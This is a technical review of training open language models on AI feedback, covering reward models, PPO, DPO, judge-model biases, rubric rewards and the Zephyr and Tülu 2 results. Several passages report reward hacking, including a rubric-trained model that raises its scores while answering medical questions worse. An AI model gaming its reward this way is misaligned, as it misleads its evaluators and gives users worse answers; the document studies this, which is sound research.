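# Training open language models on AI feedback: results for helpfulness, harmlessness, mathematical reasoning and hallucination

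## What AI feedback is and how a model learns from it

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model on other models' judgments of its answers. It is a variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind ChatGPT, in which people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to write answers like the ones they choose. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the name RLAIF to Constitutional AI, Anthropic's work on making a model less harmful.

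AI feedback is attractive mainly because it is cheaper than human feedback. Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs a dollar or more, and one from a leading commercial model less than a cent. The lower price opened the method to groups that could not afford human annotation, including many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download and train further. As a rule of thumb, Lambert says, AI labels are much less noisy than human labels but much more biased, so the AI judge's mistakes tend to repeat across a whole dataset instead of averaging out. Even so, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) found that AI labels gave results comparable to human ones in summarization, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue.

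### Supervised fine-tuning

Training starts from a pretrained model, which has learned only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Such a model continues a text but does not reliably answer a question. Lambert gives an example with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, a deadline in an internet gambling law and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built from the same pretrained model, replied in two sentences and stopped.

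Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual first step between the two. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ the loss is

$$-\log p(y \mid x),$$

which falls as the model assigns more probability to the given answer, token by token. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, count the loss only on the assistant's tokens, so that the model learns to write replies and not users' questions.

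People can write the answers, or a stronger model, called the teacher model, can. Most open chat models of 2023 learned partly from a teacher. In *ZEPHYR*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) at Hugging Face first trained Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters, on dialogues generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. This is imitation and involves no feedback, because nothing judges what the trained model itself writes. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models of 6.7 to 65 billion parameters on twelve instruction datasets, several of them written by OpenAI's models. The best of the resulting models were the first Tülu models. Wang and colleagues left reinforcement learning to future work because open resources for it were still rare. Because their training was also imitation, the paper provides no direct evidence about AI feedback, although people often mention it together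 with work that does.

SFT shows the model answers to copy but none to avoid, and qualities such as tone or caution have no single correct text. These limits motivate the methods that follow. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in the statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (not Lambert's book, which has the same main title), add that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. This argument is weak for models. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, point out that a comparison can take a model more computation than writing an answer, since it has to read several answers first. So comparisons from a model are worth collecting only for what they teach the model being trained.

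### Preference pairs and the reward model

A preference pair consists of one prompt and two answers, one marked as better. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human preferences, in which a user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source. The user preferred GPT-4's answer. The pair does not record why, so the choice could reflect the correct name, the advice or the longer reply, and a model trained on many such pairs may learn to favor any of the three.

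To learn from pairs, developers need an assumption that connects choices to scores. Almost all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score $r$, and that the probability of choosing answer $y_w$ over answer $y_l$ depends only on the difference:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

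Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt would not change these probabilities, so a reward of 4.2 has no meaning on its own.

A reward model is a network that estimates these scores. Developers usually take a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it to minimize $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the dataset, which pushes the score of the better answer, $y_w$, above that of the worse one, $y_l$. The reward model can then score new answers without calling the original judge again.

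### Reward, penalty and PPO

The obvious next step would be to train the language model to earn the highest reward it can. In practice developers maximize the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the reference model, is a frozen copy of the starting model, normally the model after SFT. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. To compute it, divide the probability that $\pi$ assigns to an answer by the probability that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ assigns to it, take the logarithm, and average over answers that $\pi$ generates. The constant $\beta$ sets how much this divergence reduces the reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that has become 148 times as probable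 as it was at the start (a log-ratio of 5) has its reward reduced by 0.5.

The penalty exists because the reward model is an approximation, and it is decent only for answers like those in its training data. Optimization favors any answer that scores highly, including answers whose scores are wrong. This leads to reward hacking, in which the reward rises without an improvement in what it was meant to measure. Liu and colleagues list the usual symptoms as repetition, excessive length and exaggerated style, which reward models score highly but people do not.

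Reward hacking differs from overfitting, as Lambert explains. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. A model that has hacked its reward also does well on new examples, but by the wrong measure. In an Anthropic experiment that Lambert reproduces, researchers split a preference dataset in half, trained a separate reward model on each half and optimized a language model against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. The labels came from humans, so careful human annotation does not prevent the problem. A KL penalty slows reward hacking but does not prevent it.

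The standard algorithm for this objective is proximal policy optimization (PPO). The model writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. A second network, the value model, estimates how much reward to expect at each point in an answer. PPO raises the probability of tokens that led to more reward than estimated and lowers the probability of those that led to less. To keep each update small, a clipping rule removes any gain from moving a token's probability beyond a set fraction in the favoured direction. The updated model then writes new answers, and the cycle repeats. This is called online training because the answers come from the model as it changes.

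PPO takes a lot of memory and compute because it needs four networks: the model in training, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) notes that the value model is typically about as large as the model in training. The paper introduces group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which replaces the value model with the average reward of several answers to the same question.

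### Direct preference optimization

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced DPO, a method for training on preferences without a reward model or sampling during training. DPO made preference training affordable for small teams, and most open chat models that learn from AI feedback have used it or a related method.

The derivation begins with the objective above, which has an exact solution. For any reward $r$, the best model is the reference model with each answer's probability reweighted by its reward:

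$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Nobody can compute this directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. But taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \left( \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \log Z(x) \right).$$

Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and in that difference the term with $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but probabilities any language model can report:

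$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

averaged over the dataset. The quantity $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ acts as an implicit reward.

*ZEPHYR* misprints DPO's formula for the reward, omitting the first logarithm so that $\beta$ multiplies the bare ratio of probabilities. The error would matter to anyone implementing the formula, because a ratio can't fall below zero, so there would be almost nothing to gain from making a bad answer rarer still. Tunstall and colleagues include the logarithms in the training objective a few lines later.

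At the start of training the model and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are 0, the margin is 0 and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = 0.693$. Suppose that after some training the better answer has a log-ratio of +2 (about 7.4 times as probable as before) and the worse one has a log-ratio of −3 (about a twentieth as probable). With $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Tunstall and colleagues used, the margin is $0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$ and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.5) = 0.474$. The pair also has less influence on the next update, because each pair is weighted by $\sigma$ of the negative margin, which has fallen from 0.50 to 0.38. If the two log-ratios were swapped, the loss would be 0.974 and the weight 0.62. Rafailov and colleagues report that without this weighting the model can degenerate.

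DPO's loss can fall even when the better answer becomes less probable. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 also differ by 5, so they give the same margin and the same loss of 0.474, although the better answer is now only 37% as probable as it was at the start. According to Lambert, DPO often lowers the probability of both answers, and lowers that of the worse one more. The lost probability moves to other answers, possibly ones that appear in no pair. It is not well understood how much harm this does in practice.

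Basic DPO is also offline, meaning it trains on a fixed set of response pairs, often written by other models, and never evaluates the new responses the model writes as it learns. Lambert interprets the controlled comparisons as showing that online reinforcement learning performs slightly better, and that the choice of data usually matters more than the choice of algorithm.

### Four sources of feedback

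This mathematics is the same no matter who or what judged one answer to be better. For open models, these judgments have come from four kinds of source.

A judge model can rank whole answers by scoring one or more answers to a prompt against written criteria, such as helpfulness and honesty. Zephyr learned this way from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers with GPT-4's ratings. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used the same dataset and Zephyr's recipe to train Tülu 2 at up to 70 billion parameters. A ranking can cover any quality that someone can describe, but its reliability depends on how well the judge model evaluates that quality.

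For mathematics, a model can label each step of a solution, which catches solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. *WizardMath* (2023) used GPT-4 to mark each step of generated solutions as correct or incorrect. It then used these labels to train a process reward model, which scores each step instead of only the final answer, and ran PPO. Judging a step is a narrower task than ranking responses and has a right answer, but GPT-4's labels can still be wrong.

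Labels can also come from known answers. For many mathematical problems, a program can compare the model's answer with the correct one. *DeepSeekMath* built its reward model's training data using a method from Math-Shepherd, an earlier project, which gives a step a good label if solutions continued from it tend to reach the correct answer. No model judges the steps to produce these labels, but the reward model trained on them is still an approximation, and a model in training can exploit its errors.

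Finally, a model can check facts by splitting an answer into separate claims and comparing each with a reference text. The share of supported claims becomes a score, which developers can turn into preference pairs or use directly as a reward. Unlike a judge that ranks answers by general impression, a fact checker relies on evidence, but it has trouble with claims the reference text doesn't cover. A related method gives the judge a rubric, which is a list of criteria written for the particular prompt. Lambert lists factuality among the skills that training on rubrics has improved.

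| Model | Trained from | What supplied the judgments | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu (Wang and colleagues) | Llama | Nothing; it imitates answers by people and by OpenAI's models | SFT only |
| Zephyr (Tunstall and colleagues) | Mistral 7B | GPT-4's ratings of whole answers | DPO |
| Tülu 2+DPO (Ivison and colleagues) | Llama 2 | GPT-4's ratings of whole answers | DPO |
| *WizardMath* | Llama 2, Mistral 7B and others | GPT-4's verdict on each solution step | PPO |
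| *DeepSeekMath* | DeepSeekMath-Base 7B | A reward model with labels derived from checked answers | GRPO |

### What counts as RLAIF

Authors disagree about how many of these models were trained with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), partly because they disagree about which algorithms qualify. Rafailov and colleagues present DPO as a way to avoid reinforcement learning, and on that view Zephyr and Tülu 2 used AI feedback without any RL. Tunstall and colleagues called Zephyr's method distilled direct preference optimization. Ivison and colleagues described the same step in Tülu 2 under the heading "RLHF training", although the ratings came from GPT-4. Sharma and colleagues count DPO on AI-ranked pairs as RLAIF, which is reasonable because DPO optimizes the same objective as the older methods. Lee and colleagues use a narrower standard case, in which a reward model is trained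 on AI labels and then used for reinforcement learning. They give a separate name, direct-RLAIF, to the variant that takes its rewards straight from a language model.

Liu and colleagues distinguish RLAIF from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program or another external tool checks the answer, and they put *DeepSeekMath* in the verifiable group. *Tulu 3* (2024) makes the same distinction in its training sequence, listing separate model versions after SFT, after DPO and after a last stage with verifiable rewards. *DeepSeekMath* fits neither category well, since its labels trace back to an answer key but the rewards in training came from a learned model. *WizardMath* is easier to classify as RLAIF because it used GPT-4 to label and PPO to train, but the paper calls its method Reinforcement Learning from Evol-Instruct Feedback.

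Using the term "AI feedback" broadly is practical because it groups results that all raise the question of whether the feedback caused the gain. The source of the feedback still needs to be stated each time, because a judge model that favors long answers fails differently from a reward model that misjudges algebra.

### The four benchmarks

Two benchmarks for mathematics and two for chat recur throughout this literature. The mathematics benchmarks are GSM8K, which consists of grade-school word problems, and MATH, which consists of much harder high-school competition problems. Both are scored by the percentage of final answers that are correct. In *WizardMath*, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters got 14.6% on GSM8K and 2.5% on MATH before any fine-tuning, while the best proprietary models in the same comparison reached 96.4% on GSM8K (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and 94.8% on MATH (OpenAI's o1).

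Chat has no answer key, so both chat benchmarks use an evaluator model to score the finished model's answers, as a judge does during training. AlpacaEval measures how often GPT-4 prefers a model's answers to those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, on 805 instructions from five earlier test sets. MT-Bench tests models on two-turn conversations in eight areas, including writing, coding and mathematics. GPT-4 rates each reply from 1 to 10, and the score is the average. For Zephyr and Tülu 2, GPT-4 therefore both judged answers for the training data and evaluated the finished models.

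## Collecting preferences from a judge model

To build UltraFeedback, the dataset behind Zephyr and Tülu 2, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected prompts, had several models answer each one and asked GPT-4 to score the answers.

The 63,967 prompts came from six public datasets. About 40,000 were chat-style requests, and most of the rest came from FLAN, a collection of conventional language tasks. Two smaller sets contain questions designed to elicit false answers, and one of them, TruthfulQA, is also a benchmark. For each prompt, Cui and colleagues drew four models at random from a pool of 17, ranging from Alpaca-7B to GPT-4. They also gave each model a short principle to follow, such as being truthful, to make the answers more varied.

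GPT-4 then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty (whether the answer expresses doubt where it should) and helpfulness. The scoring prompt defined each score and showed all four answers together. GPT-4 had to give a reason for every score. The finished dataset has 255,864 scored answers.

### From four scores to one pair

DPO needs pairs, so someone has to convert the scores. Suppose a prompt asks for a two-sentence explanation of why leaves change color, and GPT-4 gives these (invented) scores:

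| Answer | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.50 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.25 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.50 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.75 |

For Zephyr, Tunstall and colleagues used the answer with the highest mean score as the preferred answer and picked the rejected answer at random from the other three. In this example, A is the preferred answer, and B, C and D each have a one-in-three chance of becoming the rejected answer. The remaining two are not used.

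They chose the rejected answer at random, rather than always pairing A with the lowest-scoring answer, D, to make the pairs more diverse and the DPO task harder. D is wrong and ignores the instructions, so a model that has been through SFT would probably learn little from avoiding it. B and C are closer to what such a model might write.

The drawback is noisier labels. A and B differ by only one point in total across four aspects, and GPT-4 could easily have scored them the other way round. DPO's loss also ignores the size of the gap, so preferring A to B counts the same as preferring A to D. B is the more truthful answer, so this pair trains the model to prefer a slightly less truthful one. This can happen with any method that averages separate qualities into one number.

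Ties are another complication, because averages of whole-number scores are often equal. *ZEPHYR* describes the rejected answer in one place as a random lower-scoring one and in another as any of the remaining three. Taken literally, the second rule would allow pairs in which both answers have the same score.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), a study from Apple, made the opposite choice about difficulty and kept only the 40% of pairs whose answers differed most on at least one criterion, on the grounds that near-equal answers carry little signal. The two choices conflict less than they appear to, since the answers in Apple's pairs all came from a single model and were probably more alike to begin with.

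### Who writes the candidate answers

Cui and colleagues used many models partly so that style would not predict quality. If all the good answers came from GPT-4 and all the bad ones from small Llama models, a reward model could learn to reward GPT-4's phrasing regardless of content. So the pool includes models from the same family at different sizes, whose answers sound similar but vary in quality.

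The alternative is to sample the answers from the model being trained. The checklist study drew two answers per prompt from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model it went on to train, at a high sampling temperature so that they would differ. Such pairs target mistakes the model makes, but they can't show it anything it would never write. A dataset that includes GPT-4's answers can do that, and training on it may partly amount to imitating GPT-4.

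### Scores or comparisons

A judge model can score answers one at a time or pick the better of two. Scoring takes fewer calls to the judge. Four answers need four scores but six comparisons, or twelve if the judge compares each pair in both orders.

A judge model's ratings of individual answers often disagree with its pairwise comparisons. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had GPT-3.5-Turbo rate answers from Alpaca-7B on a scale of 1 to 7, then separately compare the same answers in pairs. They converted the ratings to preferences (a 5 beats a 4, equal ratings tie) and found that these disagreed with the pairwise preferences 58% of the time across 42,000 comparisons, and 59% of the time for human annotators across 500 comparisons.

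In most of the disagreements between ratings and comparisons, one method called the answers equal while the other picked a winner. The two methods favored opposite answers in 8.9% of all cases for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 14.2% for people. Among cases where both methods picked a winner, they disagreed 38% of the time for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 34% for people. Alpaca's answers were often close in quality, which makes disagreement more likely, so a dataset with a wider spread of models should show less of it.

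The choice between ratings and comparisons also affected the finished system. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca answers. When people compared the results with text-davinci-003's answers, the comparison-trained version won 45.1% of the time and the ratings-trained version 39.2%, against 33.9% for plain Alpaca. When people rated the answers instead, the ratings-trained version did slightly better. An evaluation therefore favours training data collected in the same format.

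Comparisons are also easier to manipulate than absolute scores. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) added features that a judge favors but that don't improve the answers. Preferences flipped in about 35% of direct comparisons, but only 9% of absolute scores.

UltraFeedback is a compromise in which GPT-4 gave each answer numerical scores on four aspects while looking at all four answers. Cui and colleagues compared these scores with a single overall score that GPT-4 gave each answer without seeing the others. A reward model trained on the four-aspect scores matched human preferences 71.0% of the time on average over four datasets, compared with 69.9% for one trained on the overall scores. About three quarters of the difference came from one dataset, WebGPT. The two versions differ both in the number of aspects and in whether GPT-4 saw the answers together, so the test can't show which of these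 helped.

### The order of the answers

Judge models tend to favor an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Lee and colleagues measured this position bias by showing three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 each pair of summaries twice, reversing the order the second time. The largest model chose the same position both times for 18% of pairs, and the smallest for 56%. In these cases, the largest model nearly always chose the first summary, while the two smaller models nearly always chose the second.

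Newer models still show position bias, to very different degrees. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that Llama 3 8B gave inconsistent verdicts in 76.2% of cases when the order of the answers was reversed, compared with 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and measured how far the share of wins for the first position differed from one half. The difference ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen 3 8B was also among the judges most likely to give the same verdict when asked the same question again, with almost identical results, so repeating questions in the same order would not reveal the bias.

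Developers also can't just subtract a known position bias, because its direction depends on the task. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favored the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used pairs of summaries, the same model strongly favored the second. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the effect is strongest when the two answers are close in quality. Zephyr's random choice makes such pairs more common.

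The standard remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, reversing the order of the answers the second time, and combine the results. Lee and colleagues averaged the probabilities the judge gave each answer in the two orders. If the judge gives answer A a 90% chance when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, the label is 65% for A. Bansal and colleagues recorded a tie whenever the verdict flipped, which is one reason GPT-3.5-Turbo produced so many ties. Both methods double the number of calls to the judge.

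Scoring each answer separately avoids bias from the order of the answers, but a scoring prompt still lists its criteria and possible scores in some order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) treats the effect of that order as position bias too, and averages a judge's scores over balanced orderings of the list.

### What to tell the judge

A developer can simply ask the judge which answer is better, or can also define "better". Lee and colleagues compared a short question with detailed instructions like those given to human raters. For summaries, the detailed instructions raised agreement with human labels from 76.1% to 77.4%, and asking the judge to reason before answering raised it to 78.0%. For helpful dialogue, the detailed instructions made no real difference (67.8% against 67.6%), though reasoning helped a little with the short prompt. Adding eight worked examples to the detailed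 summary prompt cut agreement to 69.8%.

General instructions thus buy a point or two. Criteria written for the individual prompt can do more.

### One overall score or a checklist

A rubric, or checklist, for a translation might include whether the text is in Spanish and whether it is complete. The developer usually has a strong model write the list. In the checklist study, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct read several answers of varying quality, then listed the ways an answer could fail and gave each an importance weight. The same model later scored every answer from 0 to 100 on each item, and the answer with the higher weighted average became the preferred one in the pair.

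The study also ran a controlled comparison. It trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO several times, with prompts from the same collection and the same 72B judge, and changed how the judge scored the answers:

| Scoring method | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | AlpacaEval (length-controlled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 36.2 |
| One overall score | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 33.4 |
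| Four fixed aspects, as in UltraFeedback | 74.6 | 80.0 | 72.6 | 38.7 |
| Checklist for each prompt | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 37.1 |

The overall score made the model worse on all four benchmarks, and the checklist improved it on all four. But three of the benchmarks measure whether an answer meets explicit requirements, which is very close to what a checklist rewards. On the fourth, AlpacaEval, which measures general preference, the four fixed aspects did better than the checklist. The checklist version also used small programs to check items such as word counts. Without them, its FollowBench score was 73.8, only 1.2 points above the four-aspect version.

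Checklists also take a lot of compute. The judge scored each item 25 times to get a stable average, and labeling the data took about four days on eight H100 GPUs. Scoring each item five times kept much of the benefit and took less than half the time.

A rubric score can also serve directly as the reward in online training. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, did this for medical and scientific questions, with 7 to 20 criteria per prompt. In one version, the judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets:

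$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the weight. In another, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single score, which worked better overall. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, a model trained this way scored 35.9%, against 23.9% for one trained on a plain 1-to-10 rating. Part of the gain came from the reference answers used to write the rubrics. A judge that simply compared each answer with the reference, with no rubric, already got the model to 31.7%. Gunjal and colleagues also tried one generic rubric for every prompt, and it did worse than the specific ones.

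A serious weakness of adding up criteria is that an answer can miss the essential item and still outscore one that satisfies it. For example, an invented rubric using Gunjal and colleagues' weights might have one essential item (1.0), one important item (0.7) and three optional ones (0.3 each). An answer that satisfies only the essential item scores 1.0 out of 2.6, or 0.38, while one that satisfies everything else scores 0.62.

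*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that training exploits this. After training on summed medical rubrics, Qwen3-4B's score on detailed rubrics of the same kind rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria for whether the answer gets the main decision right fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In response to "My baby has a fever," the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. Length was more a symptom than the cause, since cutting the answers by 42% did not restore the score. A stronger KL penalty restored it only by stopping the model from learning.

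Grouping the criteria without rewording them, and giving credit only when an answer met every criterion in a group, recovered about a third of the loss. The paper's full method rewrites the groups and adds conditions that void a group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. It scored 36.8, still far below the untrained model. AI judges did all this scoring, but two judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers. Both preferred the trained model on writing tasks, however, so the damage from training depends on whether missing one point can ruin an answer.

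*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different flaw in fixed weights, which ignore how well a criterion separates the answers being compared. A criterion that every answer meets doesn't help identify the best one. The paper's statistical weighting beat ordinary GRPO by an average of 1.7 points across four datasets.

### How good the labels are

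The usual check on a judge model is how often it agrees with people. Cui and colleagues had three students compare 400 pairs of answers, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time. Random guessing would give 33%, because ties were allowed. The students agreed with each other 55% to 58% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with their majority vote 68.6% of the time. On these prompts, GPT-4 therefore matched a person's preferences about as well as another person did, which is a modest standard because the students often disagreed.

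Norman and colleagues ran a more recent test of 21 judges in March and April 2026. On MT-Bench pairs with a clear human preference, all the judges agreed with the human experts between 79% and 85% of the time. GPT-4o, from 2024, got 83.2%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 2026, got 84.9%. Scores varied much more on JudgeBench, whose pairs have one objectively correct answer. GPT-4o got 66.7% there, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 96.4%. Judges have become far better at identifying correct answers but hardly any better at predicting human preferences, probably because people's preferences differ, which leaves little room to improve. Norman and colleagues had switched off the models' built-in reasoning, so the newer judges may do better still with it on.

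They also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. On MT-Bench it ranged from 0.38 to 0.51, which looks much worse than 79% to 85%. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance, but the arithmetic doesn't support that. With their own estimate of one-third chance agreement, 85% would give a kappa of about 0.78. The likelier explanation is that the percentages leave out pairs that people called ties while kappa includes them, in which case the low values mostly reflect trouble recognizing ties.

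Better agreement with human preferences does not guarantee better training results. In the checklist study, the reward model Skywork-27B predicted human preferences on the benchmark RewardBench more accurately than the checklists did, yet training on its choices gave worse results on all three instruction-following benchmarks. Lee and colleagues similarly found that labels from their short prompt produced a more accurate reward model than labels from their detailed prompt, but a worse summarizer.

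### AI labels against human labels

The surest test of AI labels is to train one model on them and another on human labels, then have people compare the results. Lee and colleagues did this in 2023, training the smallest PaLM 2 both ways and using the largest as the judge that produced the AI labels. Their numbers are now dated, but the design is still good.

| People's verdict | AI labels | Human labels |
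|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the SFT model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the SFT model's | 63% | 64% |
| Replies rated harmless (SFT model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

In direct comparisons, people preferred the AI-trained model's summaries 50% of the time and its helpful replies 52% of the time, and neither result was distinguishable from a tie. Both trained models wrote longer summaries than the SFT model, which accounted for much of their lead over it. After a statistical correction for length, their win rates against the SFT model fell from 71% and 73% to 59% and 61%, but the two kinds of label still performed about equally well.

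That result is stronger than the label quality would suggest. The judge matched human labels on 78% of summary pairs, but Lee and colleagues had kept only pairs where the human annotator was confident. On helpful dialogue, agreement never rose above about 69%. A reward model can evidently learn a usable preference from labels that are wrong nearly a third of the time, as long as the errors aren't all biased in the same direction.

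Lee and colleagues also tried training on both human and AI labels for summaries, but this did no better than human labels alone. More recent work, which Liu and colleagues review, instead treats AI labels as a plentiful but biased substitute and uses a small number of careful human labels to correct the bias.

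## Making a chat model more helpful: Zephyr, Tülu 2 and their successors

Zephyr was trained on UltraFeedback with DPO, and developers of later open chat models copied or adapted its settings. This approach reliably raised chat benchmark scores but improved other abilities much less until developers changed the preference data.

### Zephyr's recipe

Tunstall and colleagues started from Mistral 7B, which they considered the best pretrained model of its size. They first fine-tuned it on UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million dialogues written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. After training on all of them, the model made capitalization errors and opened answers with phrases like "I don't have personal experiences", even for a question about cleaning a car. They then corrected the capitalization in the data, filtered out unhelpful dialogues, and fine-tuned the final model on the remaining 200,000 or so for one epoch.

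The second stage was three epochs of DPO on UltraFeedback, with $\beta = 0.1$ and 32 pairs per update. The peak learning rate was $5 \times 10^{-7}$, a fortieth of the rate for SFT. Ivison and colleagues later found that DPO needs a rate this low to stay stable. A typical training run took 2 to 4 hours on 16 A100 GPUs.

| Model | Parameters | Training after pretraining | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
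| Xwin-LM | 7B | AI feedback, PPO | 6.19 | 87.8 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 7B | SFT | 6.84 | – |
| Zephyr | 7B | AI feedback, DPO | 7.34 | 90.6 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 70B | Human feedback | 6.86 | 92.7 |
| WizardLM | 70B | SFT | 7.71 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Unknown | Human feedback | 7.94 | 89.4 |
| GPT-4 | Unknown | Human feedback | 8.99 | 95.3 |

Zephyr drew the most attention for scoring higher on MT-Bench than Llama-2-Chat 70B, a model ten times its size that Meta had trained on a large amount of human feedback. Llama-2-Chat 70B scored slightly higher on AlpacaEval.

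Tunstall and colleagues warn that Zephyr is much worse than proprietary models at mathematics and coding. When Ivison and colleagues ran MT-Bench, Zephyr scored 4.45 in mathematics and 5.10 in coding, compared with 9.63 in the humanities. GPT-4 scored 8.10 in mathematics and 8.60 in coding, and Llama-2-Chat 70B scored only 3.30 and 3.15. These two of the eight categories account for nearly four fifths of Zephyr's overall lead over Llama-2-Chat 70B. Zephyr probably did better in them because its base model, Mistral 7B, was better at mathematics and code than Llama 2. The feedback probably isn't the reason, since training on the same preference data lowered both scores in Tülu 2.

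Zephyr's AlpacaEval score of 90.6% is also less reliable than it looks, because the benchmark did not specify at the time which version of GPT-4 should compare the answers. Ivison and colleagues used one fixed version for every model and got 86.3% for Zephyr. In their comparison, even Llama-2-Chat 7B scored slightly higher, at 87.3%.

### What the preference pairs added

Tunstall and colleagues trained Mistral 7B in four ways to find out which training stage mattered. The table also includes the released model, which had three epochs of DPO instead of the one used in the comparison.

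| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on UltraChat | 6.64 | 85.65 (1.23) |
| SFT on UltraChat, then SFT on UltraFeedback's top-ranked answers | 6.19 | 78.54 (1.44) |
| SFT on UltraChat, then one epoch of DPO | 7.00 | 86.07 (1.22) |
| One epoch of DPO without SFT | 4.76 | 30.76 (1.63) |
| Released model: SFT on UltraChat, then three epochs of DPO | 7.34 | 90.60 (1.03) |

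Tunstall and colleagues describe the gain from DPO as large on both MT-Bench, where it was 0.36 points, and AlpacaEval, where it was 0.42 percentage points. The AlpacaEval gain is well within the standard errors and could easily be chance. The evidence for a gain on AlpacaEval comes from the released model, which beat the SFT model by about 5 percentage points, roughly three standard errors of the difference.

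More SFT on the top-ranked answers lowered both scores, though the paper reports no impact. The 7-point drop on AlpacaEval is far too large to be noise. The most informative comparison in the table is with the DPO model, which improved after training on the same top-ranked answers, each paired with a worse answer to the same prompt. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, since SFT used a much higher learning rate and may have overwritten more of what the model had learned from UltraChat.

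DPO without SFT failed because the model hadn't learned the chat format. It often answered correctly but then went on to print the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's.

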